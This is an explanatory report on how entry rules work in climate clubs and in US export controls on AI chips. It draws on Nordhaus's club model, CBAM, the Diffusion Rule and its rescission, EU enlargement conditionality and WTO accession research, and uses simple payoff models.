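# Entry rules in climate clubs and in AI chip access: open standards, country tiers and bilateral deals

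## What are climate clubs and AI chip access tiers, and what is an entry rule?

A climate club is a group of countries that share a climate policy standard and, in the strong form, penalise the trade of countries outside it. In the textbook version, any country that meets the standard can join. AI chips are the advanced processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States controls their export on different terms. Since January 2025, it has drawn up tiers of countries, made deals with individual governments, and required licences for exports to countries it names.

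Climate clubs and AI chip access tiers both give something valuable to some countries and withhold it from others, so both need an entry rule. An entry rule is the rule or practice that decides which countries or companies receive a benefit, and on what conditions. Under open accession, any country that meets a published standard gets in. Under selective admission, those already inside choose whom to admit, whatever the applicant has done. The difference matters to a government considering a difficult policy change, because under selective admission it could make the change and still be refused.

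### Free riding and carbon prices

Climate clubs are a proposed solution to free riding. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and a cut in emissions helps every country, including those that contributed nothing to it. Each government therefore serves its narrow self-interest best by leaving the cuts to others.

The simplest model in *Climate Clubs*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015), has countries that differ only in size, each choosing once the policy that maximises its own welfare. The social cost of carbon is the damage that one more tonne of emissions does to the whole world. A country with 5% of world output suffers 5% of that damage, so it prices carbon at 5% of the social cost. If a tonne does $100 of harm (a round figure for illustration), this country sets a price of $5 and ignores the $95 of harm to everyone else.

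The world average price, weighted by country size, equals the efficient price multiplied by the sum of the squares of the countries' shares of output. Ten equal countries give 10 × 0.1², so the average price is 10% of the efficient one. With countries' actual shares of world output, Nordhaus gets about 12%. The assumption that countries differ only in size is crude, but his earlier, more detailed model with 12 regions gave 11%, so the simplification does not seem to drive the result. These figures leave out a further kind of free riding, in which people alive today enjoy the benefits of burning carbon while later generations bear much of the damage.

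A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of greenhouse gas emitted. A government can set the price directly with a carbon tax. Under cap-and-trade, it instead fixes the total quantity of emissions, issues permits for that quantity and lets companies trade them. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) counts 87 such policies, which directly price just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, double what it was a decade ago.

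When carbon prices differ between countries, a steelmaker that pays for its carbon can lose sales to a foreign rival that does not, and production may move abroad along with its emissions. Economists call this carbon leakage. A border charge counters it by making importers pay for the carbon that foreign producers emitted, roughly as if the goods had been made at home. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is such a charge on certain imports, including steel and cement.

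### Why a club ties trade to climate policy

Clubs work when they can keep outsiders from the benefits. Nordhaus lists four conditions: there is a resource to share, every member gains even after paying its dues, members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave. Climate policy fails on exclusion, because countries that cut emissions cannot keep the benefits of a more stable climate from countries that don't.

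Members can, however, withhold access to their markets. In Nordhaus's sketch, countries agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, for example $25 a tonne, and each reaches it through a tax, cap-and-trade or a mixture. Members then charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from countries that stay out. He calls this an external penalty, meaning one that works through a relationship unrelated to the original problem, in this case trade. The tariff affects the climate only indirectly, by making it more expensive to stay out.

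Nordhaus's tariff is different from a border charge. Under a border charge, a foreign steel mill pays for the carbon in its steel, and a toy maker in the same country pays nothing if toys are not on the list. Under Nordhaus's tariff both pay, however clean their factories, because their government has not joined the club. The tariff is meant to persuade other governments to join, while a border charge mainly protects the carbon price at home.

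### Why the United States can ration AI chips

Chips are easier to withhold than a stable climate because they are physical goods and few companies can supply the best ones. In January 2025, US firms were by far the dominant exporters of AI hardware, according to Sam Winter-Levy's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). US officials then saw no evidence that Chinese companies could export large numbers of AI chips in the near future, but Winter-Levy warned that American leverage might erode as China learned to manufacture at scale.

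Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has its chips made largely in Taiwan, so market share alone would not give the United States control over them. US law reaches them there through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to products made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, even if they never enter the United States. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended that reach for advanced chips to every destination in the world. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The framework, known as the Diffusion Rule, placed countries in three tiers of access to AI chips.

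An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Items that require a licence can still be exported if officials approve the application. The chance of approval depends largely on the review policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case judgement. In January 2026 BIS (2026) kept the licence requirement for chips such as Nvidia's H200 but changed the odds of getting a licence for buyers in China and Macau, by moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if applicants met certain conditions.

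BIS also grants standing permissions. A licence exception lets exporters ship without applying for a licence if the transaction meets the exception's terms. A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. An entry rule for chips can therefore apply to a country, a company, or both. Nordhaus's club has no real parallel to this.

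To decide which chips need a licence, and to count them, US rules use total processing performance (TPP). BIS rewrote the control-list entry for advanced chips in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the technical notes to that entry define the measure. In simplified form:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers in each operation

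Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The multiplication stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest chip controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area.

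Because the TPP of individual chips can be added together, BIS could also use it to set quotas. Under the Diffusion Rule, most countries faced a default cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A fixed TPP quota covers fewer chips as chips improve. The same 790 million TPP covers about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, at roughly 36,000 TPP each.

### Five features of an entry rule

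The first test of an entry rule is whether its standard is published, meaning that a government can read in advance what it would have to do. A carbon price of $25 a tonne clearly passes. The Diffusion Rule is a harder case. BIS gave two criteria for the top tier: the government had taken measures to prevent diversion (the onward transfer of controlled chips to a buyer or country that may not receive them), and the country had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common security interests of the United States and its allies. A government could read both and still not know whether its country qualified. The requirements for companies were much more concrete. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists FedRAMP High, an existing US government security standard for cloud services, among them.

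Entry rules also differ in who judges compliance. In the textbook climate club, the members presumably would. A carbon price leaves them less to argue about than a promise does, although they would still have to agree on how to convert a mix of taxes and permits into one number. For chips, the government that controls access also judges compliance. BIS reviewed the quotas with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

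The benefit may be all-or-nothing or graduated. Under Nordhaus's uniform tariff, a country with a carbon price of $24 faces the same tariff as a country with none, so a government that cannot reach the $25 threshold has no trade reason to try for $15. CBAM is graduated because importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The Diffusion Rule had steps. A country under the cap could have it raised by up to 100% if its government gave security assurances that the US government accepted.

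An entry rule may also limit the number of members. A climate club has room for every country, and each new member enlarges the market that outsiders are missing. BIS set no maximum number of favoured countries, but it capped the computing power that most countries could receive. It did this for security, to keep recipients below what the most advanced models require, and not because chips had run out. Chips for validated end users did not count towards the country's cap, so a country could receive more chips through those users.

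The last question is how easily those inside can withdraw admission, which matters because applicants often find it hard to undo what they did to get in. According to Winter-Levy, the Emirati technology company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and in exchange got access to Nvidia chips after months of negotiation. The United States controlled that access through licences, and it can refuse the next licence far more quickly than a company can rebuild a network. Licences under the Diffusion Rule would also generally have lasted one year, and BIS published quotas only as far as 2027.

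The table sets out four arrangements on these features. The column for bilateral deals takes G42 as its model, and later deals may differ.

| Feature | Textbook climate club | CBAM | Diffusion Rule | Bilateral chip deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Yes, a minimum carbon price | Yes, a charge on the carbon in listed goods | Partly: vague for countries, detailed for companies | No, the terms emerge in negotiation |
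| Who judges | The members | EU and national authorities | BIS, with other US departments | The US government |
| Shape of the benefit | All-or-nothing | Graduated | Graduated, in steps | Whatever the parties agree |
| Limit on places | None | None | No limit on countries, but a cap on chips for most | No formal limit, but each deal takes months |
| Withdrawal | The tariff returns if the carbon price falls below the minimum | The charge rises if the foreign carbon price falls | BIS can amend its lists and quotas | Easy: officials can refuse further licences |

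### Where the simple contrast goes wrong

Existing climate clubs do not fit neatly into the table's left-to-right order from open to closed. Nordhaus wrote that his club "will never exist in its pure form". The G7 (2022) announced a Climate Club open to countries committed to carrying out the Paris Agreement in full, but with no common carbon price to meet and no penalty for staying out, so meeting the entry rule makes little difference. CBAM combines an open rule with a selective one. Any exporter can lower its bill by paying a carbon price at home, but a country that wants a complete exemption has to join the EU's carbon market or link its own to it, and a link needs the EU's agreement.

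The United States did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, though many accounts say it did. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). In it, the agency told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said that it planned a regulation to formalise the rescission. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the text of the regulations had not changed. In August 2026 the licence exception for top-tier countries was still in the government's online code, under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

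BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. It removed most of the rule but kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. During those eighteen months, US regulations still contained caps on countries' chip imports and a way for governments to raise them by giving assurances. Governments had nothing to gain by giving assurances, because BIS had said it would not enforce the caps.

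## When does it pay a country to meet an entry condition?

Complying with an entry condition often burdens the applicant but does too little to change what it receives. The unenforced chip caps are an extreme case of this problem.

Suppose access is worth B to a country and meeting the condition costs C. Call the country's chance of access p1 if it complies and p0 if it does not. It can expect p1 × B − C from complying and p0 × B from doing nothing, so complying pays when

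B(p1 − p0) > C

A country's incentive to comply depends on how much compliance raises its chance of admission. If it would probably get in anyway, it has little to gain by complying, even if compliance gives it a high chance of admission. The table shows this for access worth 100 and a compliance cost of 30. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | p1 | p0 | 100 × (p1 − p0) | Net gain from complying |
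|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90 | 60 |
| Discretionary tier | 0.50 | 0.30 | 20 | −10 |
| Country that expects access through friendship | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −30 |
| Country that expects refusal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −30 |

A country that expects access through friendship alone has as little reason to comply as one that expects refusal, because either would spend 30 on complying without changing whether it gets access.

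With these values the gap has to exceed 0.3. A strict gatekeeper that admits 50% of the countries that comply and 5% of the rest still leaves a complying country with a gain of 15. A lenient one that admits 95% of those that comply and 70% of the rest leaves it with a loss of 5. A smaller gap can be enough if access is worth more. In the discretionary tier in the table, a country gains from complying once access is worth more than 150.

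The formula applies to each country separately, but in a trade club B also depends on how many other countries have joined. Coalition models account for this dependence.

### Access that can be taken away

A benefit of 20 a year for five years is worth 100, ignoring interest. Suppose the first year is safe, but before each later year the country has an even chance of losing the benefit for good. The expected value is then 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25, or 38.75. Under the open standard, the net gain from complying falls from 60 to about 5. In the discretionary tier, the loss grows from 10 to about 22.

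This assumes that a country can lose access even if it complies, for instance after an election in the gatekeeper's country or a dispute about something else. If the gatekeeper withdraws access only when a country stops complying, the threat instead gives members a reason to keep their policies in place.

Whether the applicant can undo its commitment also matters. A parliament can repeal a carbon tax if the promised benefit disappears, whereas G42 could not cheaply put its Huawei equipment back. Suppose compliance costs 6 a year instead of 30 at the start, and the country can stop paying when it loses access. With the same 50% chance of losing access each year, the expected cost drops to about 11.6. Leaving aside the chance of refusal, the net gain rises from about 9 to about 27. A gatekeeper that cannot promise lasting access will therefore find it easier to get commitments that the applicant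 can undo, although these are presumably worth less to the gatekeeper.

### A single threshold or a sliding scale

Whether an all-or-nothing reward like that of Nordhaus's club is a good design depends on how far the outsiders have to go.

In a simple example with two countries, the cost of reform rises with the square of its extent, so going halfway costs a quarter as much as full compliance. Full compliance would cost the first country 80 and the second 120, and any country that qualifies is certain to be admitted. If the reward is 100 for full compliance and nothing for less, the first country complies fully and the second does nothing. If the reward is instead 1 for each per cent of the way to full compliance, the first country stops at about 63% and the second at about 42%, because going further would cost each of them more than it would earn.

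The threshold gets more from the country that can afford full compliance, while the scale gets something from the country that can't. The totals here are nearly equal (104 for the scale, 100 for the threshold), and slightly different costs could make either one larger. Accurate measurement matters more under a threshold, because a small dispute over whether a country has reached it can decide whether that country receives 100 or nothing.

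### Evidence from EU enlargement

The European Union requires countries to adopt its body of law before they join. Ten formerly communist countries did so and joined in 2004 and 2007, but Turkey and the western Balkan countries have since had much less success with the same process. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) explains the difference with the external incentives model, in which a government meets the EU's conditions when it expects the reward to outweigh the domestic burden. Its willingness depends on the size and speed of the reward, the clarity of the conditions, the credibility of the EU's threats and promises, and the burden of adopting the rules at home.

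These factors fit the formula fairly well. The size of the reward is B, and speed affects what B is worth today. Croatia joined the EU eight years after starting negotiations. At a discount rate of 10% (again an illustrative figure), a reward of 100 that arrives after eight years is worth about 47 now. B is also smaller when a rival power offers something comparable on easier terms.

Credibility affects both probabilities. A believable threat to refuse countries that do not comply keeps p0 low, and a believable promise to admit those that do keeps p1 high. The two can conflict. An applicant that the EU hardly needs will believe the threat but has less reason to believe the promise. Vague conditions also do harm, because they lead governments to delay, do too little or take the wrong measures.

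The costs in the model fall on governments, which may lose elections or coalition partners by complying. A government may therefore reject a reform that would benefit its country. Other governments want a reform anyway and use the EU's conditions to overcome resistance at home, in which case C is low or even negative.

To test the model, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier drew on other researchers' studies and compared groups of countries whose incentives differed. For the western Balkans and Turkey, they also traced ratings of democracy and governance from the World Bank and Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political freedom. The EU's threat was as credible towards the western Balkans as in the earlier enlargement, because the EU accounted for almost 75% of the region's trade while the region supplied only about 1% of EU imports. But the promise had weakened because public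 opposition to enlargement had grown, France had made referendums on new members the normal rule, and individual member states were blocking candidates over their own disputes.

Macedonia (now North Macedonia) is the most informative case. It became a candidate in 2005, passed many laws to match the EU's, and earned repeated recommendations from the European Commission to open negotiations. Greece vetoed the negotiations because it objected to the country's name. Macedonia's adoption of EU rules slowed from 2010, picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013 when a settlement looked possible, and then slowed again. The domestic burden of reform presumably did not change on the same schedule, so the changing prospect of membership is the likelier cause.

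Turkey similarly made reforms before negotiations opened in 2005 and regressed later, as the prospect of membership receded. The cause is harder to isolate here, because the early reforms also served the governing party by weakening its opponents within the state, and the domestic consensus behind reform later broke down. In Bosnia and Kosovo, the rewards were remote, the states were weak and the opponents of reform were powerful, so any of these could explain the lack of progress.

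Near-term rewards did lead governments to make difficult decisions. Croatia cooperated with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when the EU made the start of negotiations depend on the arrest of General Ante Gotovina. Serbia entered talks with Kosovo after the EU made clear in 2011 that it could not otherwise move toward membership, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status. The EU has since attached conditions to many intermediate steps, which brings the process closer to a sliding scale. Each step offers a smaller reward than membership, but the government that makes the difficult decision is more likely to still be in office when the reward arrives.

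The model's predictions were less accurate for what happened after countries joined. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected compliance to slip because the EU could no longer offer membership as a reward. Compliance with single-market law mostly did not slip. From 2008 to 2015, most of the new members received fewer formal warnings for breaking EU law than most of the old ones, with Poland the main exception. The threat of fines from the EU's court may explain part of this, and so may the administrative systems that some countries built before joining. The prediction was more accurate for democracy. The governments of Hungary and Poland weakened democratic checks, and the EU had no credible sanction because nearly all the other member states would have had to agree to impose one.

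Schimmelfennig had made a stronger claim in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* (2005). He called EU and NATO accession conditions necessary for sustained compliance in the central and eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms. In the later journal version of *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, he and Sedelmeier concede that the model's conditions are highly abstract and need more detail to be tested well. This is a weakness because nobody observes p1 and p0 directly, and researchers may be tempted to conclude that a promise lacked credibility just because a country ignored it.

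### How much do security ties decide?

The EU tells candidates in detail what it wants, but many international organisations do not. The political scientist Christina Davis argues in her book *Discriminatory Clubs* that states write vague accession rules so that they can favour their security partners. In her summary of the book, *Who Joins the Club?* (2025), she reports that most organisations let their members approve or block candidates, typically by a vote, and that few require a standard review of whether the applicant complies. In *Members Only*, an interview with Davis, Genieser compares the organisations to golf clubs, which have hidden rules and sponsors, rather than to soccer teams, which select on performance.

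Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, studied membership of 231 economic organisations from 1949 to 2014. They excluded organisations that admit any applicant, and pairings of a country with a regional body outside its region. For each remaining combination of country, organisation and year, they recorded whether the country was a member, which it was in 36.9% of cases. They then estimated how membership varied with military alliances, trade and other factors. An alliance with the organisation's largest economy raised the probability of membership by 12 percentage points, after allowing for trade ties.

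A statistical model also sorted the observations by which of two explanations fit them better. Security ties were the better fit for 44.1% of observations and economic ties for the other 55.9%. So even in organisations set up for economic purposes, alliances mattered almost as much as trade.

The data are observational, and a shared outlook might lead countries both to form alliances and to join the same organisations. Davis and Pratt partly addressed this by studying 68 countries that gained or lost at least ten allies in a single year. Over the next five years, these countries were more likely to join organisations alongside their new allies and less likely to join those of their former allies.

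Alliances had their weakest effect in environmental organisations. Davis and Pratt suggest that bodies which restrict harmful policies have fewer favours to hand out. This is mildly encouraging for climate clubs, but a club that controls access to its members' markets would have plenty, and might come to resemble an economic organisation in this respect.

Membership figures do not show whether a country stayed outside because members refused it or because it never applied. In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf analysed separately how long 144 countries waited to apply and how long 80 applicants then negotiated to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1948 trade treaty whose work the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. Countries that voted more like the United States at the United Nations applied sooner and negotiated faster. Moving from the lower to the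 upper quartile of voting similarity raised the estimated chance of applying in the first year of eligibility by about 23 percentage points. Openness to trade had no consistent effect, although it would be expected to have one if members were selecting on trade policy. Alliances predicted earlier applications but had no statistically significant effect on the length of negotiations, perhaps because many allies had joined as founders or former colonies without negotiating.

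Some of their cases closely resemble the bottom two rows of the table. South Korea, a US ally, applied to join the GATT in 1966 after receiving assurances that it would not have to liberalise much. It joined the next year, after the group handling its application had met three times, and kept much of its trade protection. Iran applied to the WTO in 1996, but the United States blocked the creation of a group to handle its application until 2005. Iran then took four years to submit the required account of its trade policy. The delay could have had many causes, but a government that expected refusal would have had little reason to hurry.

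Neither study estimates p1 − p0, which would require comparing applicants that reformed with similar ones that did not. Both mainly measure how admission varies with friendship. Members could strongly favour their friends and p1 − p0 could still be large for countries that are neither close allies nor rivals, provided members judge those countries on what they do. Davis warns against expecting much reform when countries join mainly for status. She also finds that organisations rarely expel members, so membership is usually more secure than an export licence.

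### The case for discretion

A gatekeeper that negotiates separately with each applicant can get more reform than one that sets a common standard. Suppose two countries each value access at 100, and each unit of reform is a loss of 1 to the first country and 2 to the second. If compliance were the only way in and guaranteed admission, the first would accept up to 100 units of reform and the second up to 50. The gatekeeper could set a common standard of 50, which both would meet, or 100, which only the first would meet, and would get 100 units in total either way. A negotiator who knew both countries' losses could get 150, with 100 from the first and 50 from the second.

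The advantage of separate negotiations shrinks as applicants lose confidence in the outcome. With the open standard's gap of 0.9, the best common standard yields 90 units. Separate negotiations yield 150 units times the gap applicants perceive, so they yield more only if that gap is above 0.6. At the discretionary tier's gap of 0.2, they yield 30 units. Discretion can therefore produce more reform than a published standard, but the gatekeeper needs a reputation for keeping its word and for refusing countries that do not deliver.

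China's entry to the WTO shows how much existing members can demand when they have a strong bargaining position. When China applied to the GATT in 1986, members asked for moderate reforms. They suspended the talks after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, and when talks resumed in 1992 they demanded far more extensive changes to trade and regulatory policy. Although China was a rival state with poor odds of easy admission, it made enough of these changes to join in 2001, because access to world markets was worth so much to it. In *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, Carnegie notes that leading states may have security reasons to exclude rivals and other reasons to let them in.

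Discretion also helps against countries that comply only on paper. Applicants can see from a published standard exactly what officials will check, and some will find an easy way to pass. In the formula, C then falls almost to zero while p1 stays high, so the country gains access and the standard achieves very little. Hungary did something similar as an EU member. It forced judges into early retirement, and the EU used its legal powers to make it comply with the rules on retirement age. Hungary compensated the judges instead of reinstating them, so the damage to the courts remained. A gatekeeper free to judge the substance could reject such a remedy. Under a published standard, inspections can also catch some countries that comply only on paper, but only for abuses that the standard's drafters foresaw.

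The remaining argument for letting a gatekeeper keep its discretion is that new information may emerge, and for security goods this may be the strongest argument. A country can meet every listed condition and then change its government or alliances, or turn out to have been passing goods to a third party. GATT members could stop negotiating with China in 1989 because no rule obliged them to continue. But the same freedom lets a gatekeeper change its mind for reasons unrelated to the applicant's conduct, and an applicant deciding whether to spend 30 has to allow for that too.

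Bargaining can also shift the conditions away from the problem the entry rule was meant to solve. The United States and European governments used Iran's WTO application as leverage in talks about its nuclear programme, so trade reform alone would not have got Iran in. The concessions Gulf states made for AI chips raise a similar question about whether the gatekeeper was pursuing the rule's original purpose or something else.

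Negotiation also takes time. Jones (2009) found in *The political economy of WTO accession* that existing members held the stronger bargaining position and that the already lengthy accession process was getting longer. Each extra year of waiting reduces what access is worth to an applicant today, and so reduces what the applicant is willing to give up for it.

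## Do models and experiments show that open membership works better?

A country's gain from joining a trade club depends on which other countries are members, so economists have built models to work out which countries would join. The results support clubs that penalise outsiders. They are weaker evidence for open membership, because most modellers assumed that any country meeting the standard could join and didn't test other entry rules.

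### How Nordhaus's model works

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions: eight large countries, the EU and six groups of other countries. Before any region made a choice, he fixed the target carbon price and the tariff that members would charge on all imports from non-members. He tried four prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%, which gave 44 versions of the club. The target price always equalled the assumed social cost of carbon, so a club of all 15 regions would cut emissions by the efficient amount.

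Each region then chose either to join the club or to stay out, keep the low carbon price that suited it alone and face the tariff. It compared the two options by adding up the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage avoided and the effects on trade. The table gives Nordhaus's example for the United States, with a target carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of 4% and the other high-income countries already in the club.

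| Billions of dollars a year | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.6 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Trade effects of the tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 | 52.3 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining the club if there were no tariff, but the tariff makes joining clearly worthwhile. Of the $52.3 billion trade effect, only $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other members' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs that the United States would itself charge on imports from countries outside the club. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep its business.

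Nordhaus called a club stable if no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 different clubs, so he used a search instead of comparing every club with every other. He started from one club, moved a random set of regions in or out, and kept the change if every region that moved was better off. He repeated this until no further change met that test. In six of the 44 versions, the search never settled on one club and cycled among clubs of similar size.

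No region joined at any target price when the tariff was zero. With a tariff, participation depended heavily on the price.

| Target price per tonne | Emission cut if every region joins | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions, at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | 9 regions at a 1% tariff, all at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 regions at 2%, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 regions at 9%, and not all even at 10% |

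### Why a high carbon price empties the club

The emission cuts in the table rise in proportion to the carbon price, but their cost rises with the square of the cut. Raising the target price from $25 to $100 therefore makes joining about 16 times as expensive. In the US example, the loss from joining, before counting trade effects, would grow from $8.2 billion to about $131 billion a year. The trade effects of a 4% tariff would still be worth about $52 billion at most, because they do not depend on the carbon price.

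Each region that stays out makes the club smaller, and a smaller club's tariffs do less damage to outsiders, so more regions stay out. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. *Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) describes the same trade-off as a choice between a few countries making large cuts and a larger group with a lower carbon tax.

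The same carbon price is also much harder for some countries than for others. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, in 45%. Nordhaus calculated the target price each region would choose if the social cost of carbon were $25. It was $9 for South Africa, $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the EU. Even in a club open to everyone, then, whoever sets the price has a good deal of influence over who joins.

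### What happens when outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club would not answer its tariffs with their own. He proposed amending trade law to allow the club's tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that governments cannot credibly promise not to retaliate, because the expectation of retaliation keeps countries from imposing tariffs on each other.

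Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, model a climate club in which outsiders can retaliate with tariffs. The model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, including energy, and uses data for 2014. A group of founding members commits first. Members charge the target carbon price, trade freely with one another, and set the tariffs on outsiders that most benefit their own economies. Outsiders set their tariffs on members in the same way and keep their own carbon taxes at or near zero. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest target price at which every country would still join.

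| Founding members | Highest price that every country accepts | Cut in global emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The ideal cut is 41%, which would require every country to charge efficient carbon prices based on a social cost of $156 a tonne. So a universal club survives retaliation, but with a carbon price well below the efficient level. Unlike in Nordhaus's club, members also drop their existing tariffs on each other, so part of what attracts countries is a free trade agreement.

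With the EU and the United States as founders, countries join the club in rounds. Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Türkiye are among the first because they trade heavily with the founders. Russia joins in the next round, China in the fifth, and India and Australia last, after which no country pays the penalty tariffs. The rounds are steps in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's calculation rather than a forecast, but they show how tariffs that would not persuade China to join at first can do so once enough of its other customers have joined.

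Carbon border charges did far worse in the same model. Even the best-designed ones cut emissions by only 1.3% beyond what countries' self-interested carbon taxes achieved, which is 3.4% of the extra cut possible with full cooperation. They miss emissions from goods and services that do not cross borders. They also reduce demand for energy, which lowers its price and encourages countries without a carbon tax to burn more. Finally, the charge depends on an industry's average emissions, so individual factories have no reason to clean up. This last weakness may not apply to CBAM, which can use data from individual producers.

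The largest cut depends on the EU, the United States and China all agreeing to found the club. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that the founders keep to its rules, although this commitment would be the hardest to get in practice. They check that each founder ends up better off than it is today, but a founder might do even better by leaving and free riding on the others.

### When should members be able to refuse an applicant?

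Neither model lets members refuse an applicant, but other economists have compared open membership directly with exclusive membership, where a country needs existing members' consent to join. Finus and Rundshagen (2003), in *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, analysed six admission rules, including four exclusive ones that differ in how much unanimity they require.

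The case for openness comes from work on customs unions, whose members trade freely with each other and charge a common tariff on everyone else. *Endogenous formation of customs unions under imperfect competition* (Yi, 1996) found that a union benefits its members as a group and harms the countries outside. A companion paper, *Open Regionalism and World Welfare* (1996), compares admission rules in a model with four countries. Customs unions lead towards global free trade if any country may join, but typically hinder it if members must agree unanimously. With different assumptions about demand and production costs, however, global free trade can fail to emerge even under open membership.

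Finus and Rundshagen reached the opposite conclusion for environmental agreements, finding them more stable under exclusive membership and more stable still when admission required more unanimity. They called this counterintuitive. *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (2009) extended their argument to any agreement that benefits outsiders.

A small example with illustrative payoffs shows how both conclusions can be right. Countries A and B have an agreement, and C is thinking of joining. With no agreement, each country's payoff is zero.

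| Type of agreement | Payoffs to A, B and C with C outside | Payoffs with C inside | If anyone may join | If A and B must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs union | 10, 10, −6 | 8, 8, 8 | All three are members | A and B refuse C |
| Pollution agreement | 10, 10, 4 | 5, 5, 6 | C joins and the agreement collapses | A and B refuse C and the agreement survives |
| Club that gains from every new member | 10, 10, −6 | 12, 12, 12 | All three are members | All three are members |

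In the customs union, A and B each lose 2 when C joins, so they would keep C out if they could. Under open membership they cannot, and the total gain rises from 14 to 24. Neither A nor B will leave, because a country outside the union gets −6.

C enjoys the cleaner air even while it is outside the pollution agreement. It would still like to join because members share clean technology, mostly at A and B's expense. Once C joins, A gets only 5. If A left, it would stop paying and still benefit from whatever B and C did, which might be worth 7. B would then have to pay for C by itself, so it would leave too. A right to refuse C would have saved the agreement. Like many of these models, the example assumes that countries look only one step ahead. If A looked further ahead, it might stay.

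The admission rule therefore matters only if a newcomer makes existing members worse off, as in the first two cases. Whether members should then be able to refuse the newcomer depends largely on how well a dissatisfied member could do by leaving.

Yi's later work on free trade areas supports this explanation. Members of a free trade area each set their own tariffs on outsiders, and in Yi's (1998) model they reduce those tariffs enough to make outsiders better off. Outsiders can then free ride, and global free trade may not emerge under either admission rule. Research partnerships whose discoveries leak to rivals are similar. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* finds that exclusive membership leads to more research when a lot leaks out, although a partnership of all firms is rare under either rule.

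A stable agreement may also achieve little. In a simple version of Nordhaus's model with ten identical countries and no tariffs, the countries pair off into five agreements. The average carbon price is double what it would be if each country acted alone, but only a fifth of the efficient price.

A penalty tariff makes a pollution agreement more like a customs union, because a member that leaves loses market access. This strengthens the case for open membership, but the tariff may also give members a reason to keep others out. In Nordhaus's example, the United States gained $36.7 billion a year from taxing outsiders. It would lose that gain if they all joined, and the extra emission cuts might not make up for the loss. A published standard with automatic admission would stop members from excluding countries just to keep taxing them. The argument does not apply directly to AI chips, because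 a new recipient may harm the supplier's security.

### Tiers can have published standards

A club with open membership can require different policies from different countries. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) proposes a club with two tiers. Countries that choose to join form the first tier. Every other country must charge at least a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price, called the match rate, or face tariffs. A government can work out its minimum price from the match rate and the first tier's average price alone. If the match rate is 43% and the average price is $100, a country in the second tier must charge at least $43.

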